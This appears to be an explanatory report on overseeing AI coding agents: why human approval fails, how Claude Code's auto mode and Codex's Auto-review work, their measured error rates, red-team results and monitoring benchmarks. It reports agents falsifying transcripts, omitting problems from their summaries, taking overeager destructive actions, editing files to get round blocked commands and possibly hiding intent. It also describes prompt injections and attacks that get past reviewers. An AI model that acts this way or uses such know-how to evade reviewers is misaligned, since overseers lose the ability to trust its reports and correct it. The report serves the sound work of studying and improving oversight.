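Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. The more work an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is happening. They then have to take over when the system fails, which is when they most need both. A user who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position when they have to judge the 51st command after the agent chose the first 50.

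One reason human approval fails is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. A related tendency is anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Every approval prompt contains such a recommendation, since the agent has already decided what to do.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) measured how far an agent's preferences influence experts. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and the agent argued for its option honestly.

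Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Because both options were defensible, the trial does not show that the analysts would have accepted an error. But it suggests that a person's agreement may add little independent judgement, even when the person is an expert and believes the decision was their own. The German news site KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

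Approvers may also lack situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on and understanding its significance. People gain much of this awareness by doing a task themselves, so those who only supervise have to reconstruct it, often while busy with something else.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise problems in an agent's finished work. The 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code in some tasks contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 that the solution met all requirements. An overseer who feels this sure has little reason to look again or ask for help.

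Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful attempts, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

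Attackers could exploit these weaknesses. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents can fail in ways that developers cannot foresee, so people have to supervise them while they work. But agents produce more information than people can follow, and current products do little to help. As users hand over more work, they practise the underlying skills less and think less critically about the results, so they become less able to notice mistakes. New users may never acquire the skills.

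Poor oversight could also influence how developers train later agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop:

1. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds convincing.
2. The developer counts the approval as a sign that the agent did well.
3. Training on such signals favours whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. Later users find it harder to see what deserves their attention, and approve even more.

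They call this reward hacking of human oversight. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to reward. This can happen, without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer means someone has checked the work.

The loop is hypothetical, and whether it occurs depends on how developers use approvals in training. They could break it by independently checking a sample of approved actions before training on them.

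The evidence for long-term skill loss is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about older forms of automation, users' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is not evidence of lasting skill loss. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* shows why such a loss would matter. Researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months or years to find out whether they lose skill.

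The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for users to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners do, but *Looks Fine to Me* found that people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding defects.

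A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust. Better software also can't help much if an organisation chooses reviewers without the necessary expertise or makes people review prompts all day.

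The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that existing rules already require oversight. They add that training on human preferences would pass the errors of inattentive raters on to the system. This point applies less if developers replace human ratings with AI ones, but people would then have fewer chances to correct the system through feedback.

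Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that approval prompts work badly, but they disagree about the remedy. Anthropic has handed most approval decisions to an automated reviewer, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the work so that people can do it well. Their case depends on whether such redesigns improve detection.

### Redesigning human review

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures and recommend combining several. Researchers have tested few of them on people who oversee AI agents, but some results suggest what to expect.

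In **batch review**, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. This interrupts the user less often and puts related actions side by side. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands, though they may simply have been more careful people.

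Reviewing a finished batch comes too late to stop irreversible actions, unless the agent has worked on a copy. It also postpones the reading without reducing it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

**Committing to a view first** means that the user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which is meant to prevent anchoring. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues suggests this protection may be weak. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points. These analysts had not followed a formal commitment procedure, so this was not a direct test. The method is also impractical for many shell commands, because the user has no view on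 the command until the agent proposes it.

Yan did test having users set rules in advance. A third group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted later, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. In total they blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on each action individually, yet they felt similarly in control.

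The participants did not know which actions their rules would cover, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. A rule against accessing private information would have blocked only unwanted actions in this study, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". More specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, might make people more willing to decide in advance. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

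An organisation can **plant known errors** and record whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did on a large scale in its experiment. This can reveal a problem that approval rates hide, and it is safe if only the text of the prompt changes, as in that experiment. A single planted error is little evidence about an individual reviewer, since even someone who catches half of all dangerous commands will miss it half the time.

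It is less clear that planted errors keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect fades this quickly, an organisation would have to plant errors constantly.

Telling reviewers what they missed may work better. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. But every participant received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

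Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff rather than support them. Reviewers might also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

**Breaks and rotation.** Organisations can limit how long someone reviews prompts, or alternate between work with and without AI. If fatigue caused the entire decline in Anthropic's figures, a rested reviewer would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, and about five out of six would still get through. Regular work without AI might also preserve reviewers' skills, but a test within a single session cannot measure that benefit.

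A user who wants a task finished has an incentive to approve an agent's actions, because each rejection delays the task. A separate reviewer does not have this incentive, but knows less about what the user wanted and so may find it harder to judge whether an action goes beyond the request.

Separate review also takes a lot of staff time. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. A company with that ratio could not assign a person to watch each agent, but it could require a second person to review a small number of consequential actions. A formal requirement may be more reliable than trusting people to be careful when the stakes are high. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often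 than other developers did.

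## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that replaces the human approver and allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. Each action it checks waits for its decision, so it never intervenes too late on those actions. It also doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked dangerous commands equally often regardless of session length. How much harm it prevents depends on which actions it checks and how well it judges them.

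Claude Code's auto mode is one such reviewer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has another, called Auto-review.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls behaviour overeager when the agent is trying to help but takes a step the user would not have approved. Auto mode mainly targets overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, such as confusing a shared system with a test system.

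When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code goes through up to four steps:

1. It immediately runs tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and commands that a narrow user rule already allows. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
2. It lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder. The user can check these changes later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
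3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a model that answers only yes or no. The model's instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling logs or searching for passwords. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, and users can add other services. Since the March version, Anthropic has added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to allow one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

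The reviewer has to judge what an action would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script's contents, however harmless the command looks. The reviewer also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else.

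### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

It also removes the results of tool calls, which is where prompt injections usually come from. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer never reads the file, so the file cannot mislead it. The reviewer can still block the action, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. A separate check scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

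Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs and found that the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when the explanations and results were included. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen design still has a limitation. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent got the number from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

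A subagent receives its instructions from the agent that started it, and these take the place of the user's message, so every task would look authorised to a reviewer that saw only the subagent's work. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover and can refuse it then. It reviews the subagent's individual actions as usual, then reviews the full action history when the work comes back, in case a prompt injection took control of the subagent during the task. This last check can only attach a warning to the results.

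### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, to guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, the program ends instead.

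The two limits catch different problems. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, three unrelated false alarms would almost never occur in a row, so three consecutive blocks suggest that either the agent is persisting after being blocked or the reviewer has misunderstood the task. Twenty false alarms could accumulate over about 5,000 reviewed actions, so a very long task may bring back the user even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

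### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in permitted folders and run local commands, but it cannot reach the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. The agent must request approval for any other action, and when Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to grant it.

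*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who therefore had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. These figures measure how much Auto-review reduces interruptions, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

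OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, describes several other differences from auto mode.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions under narrow user rules | Whatever the sandbox and existing rules permit |
| Reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible updates |
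| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| At the limit | User approves actions manually | Codex interrupts the turn |
| On by default | Yes, in interactive sessions | No |

Codex's reviewer can also look up missing information with read-only commands, although it rarely does. If it denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again and may still be denied.

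Where a sandbox applies, it protects more reliably than a model's judgement. A command without network access can't send a password to a stranger, however persuasive the agent is. But an agent can still delete the user's unsaved work inside a permitted folder without any review. In Claude Code, the reviewer would normally see a shell command that deletes those files, but not an edit that empties them.

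### Error rates

A reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both rates depend heavily on the test used to measure them.

| Reviewer | Test material | Who tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
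| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode, before and after changes | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding work | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Missed 12% before, 7% after |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI | Caught 90.3% |
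| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections in three categories | OpenAI | Caught 99.3% |

This table does not show that Auto-review handles overeager agents better. OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic collected its 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. It is also so small that the true miss rate for actions like those in it could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

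The 99.3% figure covers attempts to run malicious code from outside, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions auto mode reviews are dangerous. With a 17% false-negative rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the dangerous actions, miss about 2, and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. About five in six blocks would therefore be mistakes, even though the reviewer allows 99.6% of harmless actions.

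The same calculation shows why auto mode has a reasoning stage. On its own, the fast filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the real traffic. In the example, it would miss about 1 dangerous action and raise about 850 false alarms. The reasoning stage removes roughly 810 of these false alarms but lets one more dangerous action through.

These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine rates from two different sets of actions and rely on an assumption about how common dangerous actions are. Forty false alarms are tolerable mainly because the agent usually just retries after each one, without involving the user.

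### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. The agent tries to force-push, which would overwrite the recorded history of the code, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

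In an independent test of this weakness, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never checks. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the underlying files. Even among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous tasks on purpose.

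In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes to delete another person's files as well, and the reviewer approves. According to the benchmark's answer key, only the user's own files were in scope, but the request did not include that limit.

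Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in the original runs, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Of all 143 such actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed, vague request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, vague request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
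|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, and the reviewers' decisions vary. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the vague requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The Codex result also comes from an unusual setting in which the agent needed approval for changes inside the sandbox.

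A cautious reviewer that hasn't been told a rule could still enforce it by blocking any action whose scope is unclear, which is roughly what Anthropic instructs. But most of the permitted actions look equally unclear. In the original runs, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A stricter reviewer of this kind would prevent more harm mainly by blocking more actions overall, including permitted ones.

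Better models did not solve the problem either. Stronger reviewers from OpenAI and Qwen missed at least as many actions as the standard ones. Switching Claude Code's reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to judge any action that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The switch also raised wrongful blocks from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

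Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But the sentences came from the answer key and were complete, whereas a real user would have to think of every relevant restriction in advance. The participants in Yan's study of permission rules mostly avoided such decisions by choosing "ask".

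Even a clear rule does not guarantee that an automated reviewer will block an action that breaks it. Codex's reviewer rates an action's risk and the user's authorisation separately. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation. In one run where the scope was stated, the reviewer rated 30 actions as medium-risk and poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that their effects were limited or reversible.

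The study also bears on Anthropic's decision to hide tool results. Yang and colleagues had nine models use the same procedure to review out-of-scope job cancellations. When the request stated its scope, the models missed 60% of these cancellations if they saw only the job numbers, but 4% if they could also read earlier tool results showing who owned the jobs. When the request was vague, tool results did not reduce misses overall, so knowing who owns a job helps only if the reviewer also knows that ownership matters.

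Anthropic has since given its reviewer some of this missing information without showing it every tool result. For example, the reviewer is now told whether a repository is public before the agent uploads code to it, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

### Harm hidden inside a program

A familiar command that carries out a clear request can still do damage if it runs a program with hidden effects. *Shall We Approve?*, a paper from researchers at Singapore Management University, tests this with 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in damage from 71.6% with no approval step to 62.7%. On a broader set of 682 risky programming tasks, it reduced the share from 19.7% to 14.8%. The researchers ran auto mode with models from companies other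 than Anthropic, so these results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

They propose running each command first and judging it afterwards. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of an isolated environment without network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
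3. A reviewer compares these effects with the user's request.
4. The system keeps the changes if the reviewer approves, or restores the snapshot if not.

With Caper, damage fell to 7.8% on the hidden-harm tasks and 6.7% on the broader set. Each hidden-harm task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of these. When the reviewer had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it prevented slightly more damage but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

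Running a command as a trial works only if someone can undo its effects. Caper cannot take back an email, so it cuts off the network. An attacker could also write a program that behaves well in the trial run and does its damage later. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

### Attackers and models that hide their intent

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with Anthropic. It shared successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks it had not shared. Auto mode now caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is better evidence of general improvement than the fall from 12% to 7%, which includes the attacks Anthropic had already studied.

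Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, to test prompt injection. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review and its sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

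Willison (2026) responded that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Rehberger reported later that month an attack outside the commissioned test set that got past auto mode in three or four of five runs.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that hides what it is trying to do. Such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. They recommend other safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning, so it can block a harmful action without detecting the motive, but only if the action itself looks harmful.

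### From an experiment to the default

Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. The company also wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, it claimed that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

Both statements can be true, because the August claim is about typical users who click through prompts. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports that claim, as does Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how serious any harm in these sessions was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting data from a live service, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual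 approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes themselves do their riskiest work in manual sessions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if serious harm is equally common in both modes.

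Claude Code's auto mode became the default on three plans in August, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by other software and those configured for US health-privacy rules still begin in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. The user is still the default reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, although Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI in April.

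*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default than under the previous one. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning.

At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. To show that the reviewer is useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

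Some of these users still make some decisions themselves. Garner Health's platform engineering manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.

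## What an observer can see: logs, summaries and monitors

An automated reviewer decides whether an action goes ahead. An observer learns about the action from records of the agent's work, often after the action has run, and can only let the agent continue or switch it off. The records therefore have to show a problem while there is still time to switch the agent off.

### Four sources of information

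Depending on the product, an observer may have the raw log of tool calls and results, the agent's own summary, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and alerts from a monitor, which is a system that reads the agent's actions or reasoning during or after the work. The table uses the earlier example of the agent that should remove duplicate customer records but deletes real customers.

| Source | What the observer might see | How it can mislead |
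|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every deletion, with the record's number | A wrong deletion looks the same as a correct one |
| Agent's summary | "Removed 412 duplicate records" | The agent repeats its own mistake |
| Written reasoning | The agent treats two customers with the same name as one person | The text may omit what led to the action |
| Monitor's alert | A warning about mass deletion | No alert may mean that the monitor missed the problem or never read the log |

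The raw log is usually the most complete source, but it can be far too long for people to read. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to examine about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators acknowledged that the AI agents they used for this analysis were often unreliable.

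Logs can also be false. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on the break-in, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a log is better evidence if the agent can't write to it.

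A summary is much quicker to read, but the agent decides what goes into it. An agent that misunderstood the task can write an honest summary that is wrong. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's autonomy verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with the rules and its important side effects. In the database example, the observer could compare a few deleted records with the originals.

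Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, test data ended up in a model's training data, which inflated the model's score. In another, a check of an online service passed because it reused an old response instead of contacting the service. Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks until the researchers added a separate review step. Five selected cases cannot show how often this happens, but a user who read only the reported results would have had no reason to investigate.

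### AgentMonBench

Sun and colleagues also built AgentMonBench, a benchmark released in October 2026. It tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that the user never saw, and locate the evidence for them. It has three parts, with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** deletes several requirements from the document describing a programming task but leaves the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
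- **SilentSwap** keeps the document and changes five behaviours in the code. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers now accepts similar ones. The code still passes its existing tests, and the monitor has to find what changed.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

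Human reviewers checked the answer keys. The researchers then tested eight models as monitors, with and without a method called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). EBG first splits a session log into small pieces and records where each came from. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded, and sorts these groups by task. Ordinary software does all of this without a language model, and the monitor interprets the result.

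All scores run from 0 to 1. The first three columns measure how well the monitor identified the decision or change, as judged by two other AI models. The last column is the share of FeedbackTrace sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. Each cell shows the score without EBG, followed by the score with EBG.

| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace | Evidence found |
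|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
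| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

Even with EBG, the best monitors cited no correct evidence in 39% of the real sessions. A monitor could also find the right evidence without understanding it. In SilentSwap, EBG raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.43 to 0.57, but the model explained the changes no better.

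Longer records made the task harder. Averaged over three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of FeedbackTrace to 42% for the longest third. EBG raised the share for the longest third to 53%. Sessions in that third were typically about 86,000 tokens long, far below the millions of tokens in many Hugging Face transcripts.

The FeedbackTrace scores may understate what monitors notice, because the answer key contains only the decision behind one objection. A monitor gets no credit for flagging another decision that deserved attention. Every session contained something to find, so the scores give little indication of how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary sessions. The monitors also read stored records, so the benchmark does not measure whether they would raise an alert in time.

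### Synchronous and asynchronous monitoring

A synchronous check holds an action until it is cleared, while an asynchronous check happens as the agent carries on, or later. The same model could do either, but the choice greatly affects the intervention window.

Like an automated reviewer, a synchronous check can't come too late, but it slows the agent. If an agent acts every 3 seconds and each check takes 2 seconds, a 1,000-step task takes 83 minutes instead of 50. Developers can reduce the delay by holding only the riskier actions for a check, as Claude Code and Codex do.

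An asynchronous monitor doesn't slow the agent, but its delay uses up the intervention window. If an alert arrives 30 minutes after an action, the same agent will have taken another 600 steps. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's usage data, about five of those steps would be irreversible. In the fast version of the database example, the agent empties the recycle bin within a minute, so this alert would come 29 minutes too late.

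An important advantage of asynchronous monitors is that they can read a whole trajectory, or many together, and detect patterns that no single action reveals. For example, they can detect hundreds of agents trying to reach the same outside system, even though one failed login would be unremarkable. A system can also combine the two approaches by using an asynchronous alert to hold the agent's later actions for review.

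An alert that arrives after an irreversible action can still help people limit the damage. If an agent has emailed a password to a stranger, the owner can still change the password. Late alerts also help developers learn about failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unexpected misbehaviour from how users respond to it. The user has already experienced the problem by then, but the developer can look for the same failure elsewhere.

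OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use, in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. In September, OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Such reports let other developers learn from incidents that nobody prevented.

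### OpenAI's monitoring before the break-in

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents it used internally. It reviewed an agent's actions and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). In an eight-hour interaction, a mistake in the first minute could therefore go unnoticed for almost eight and a half hours.

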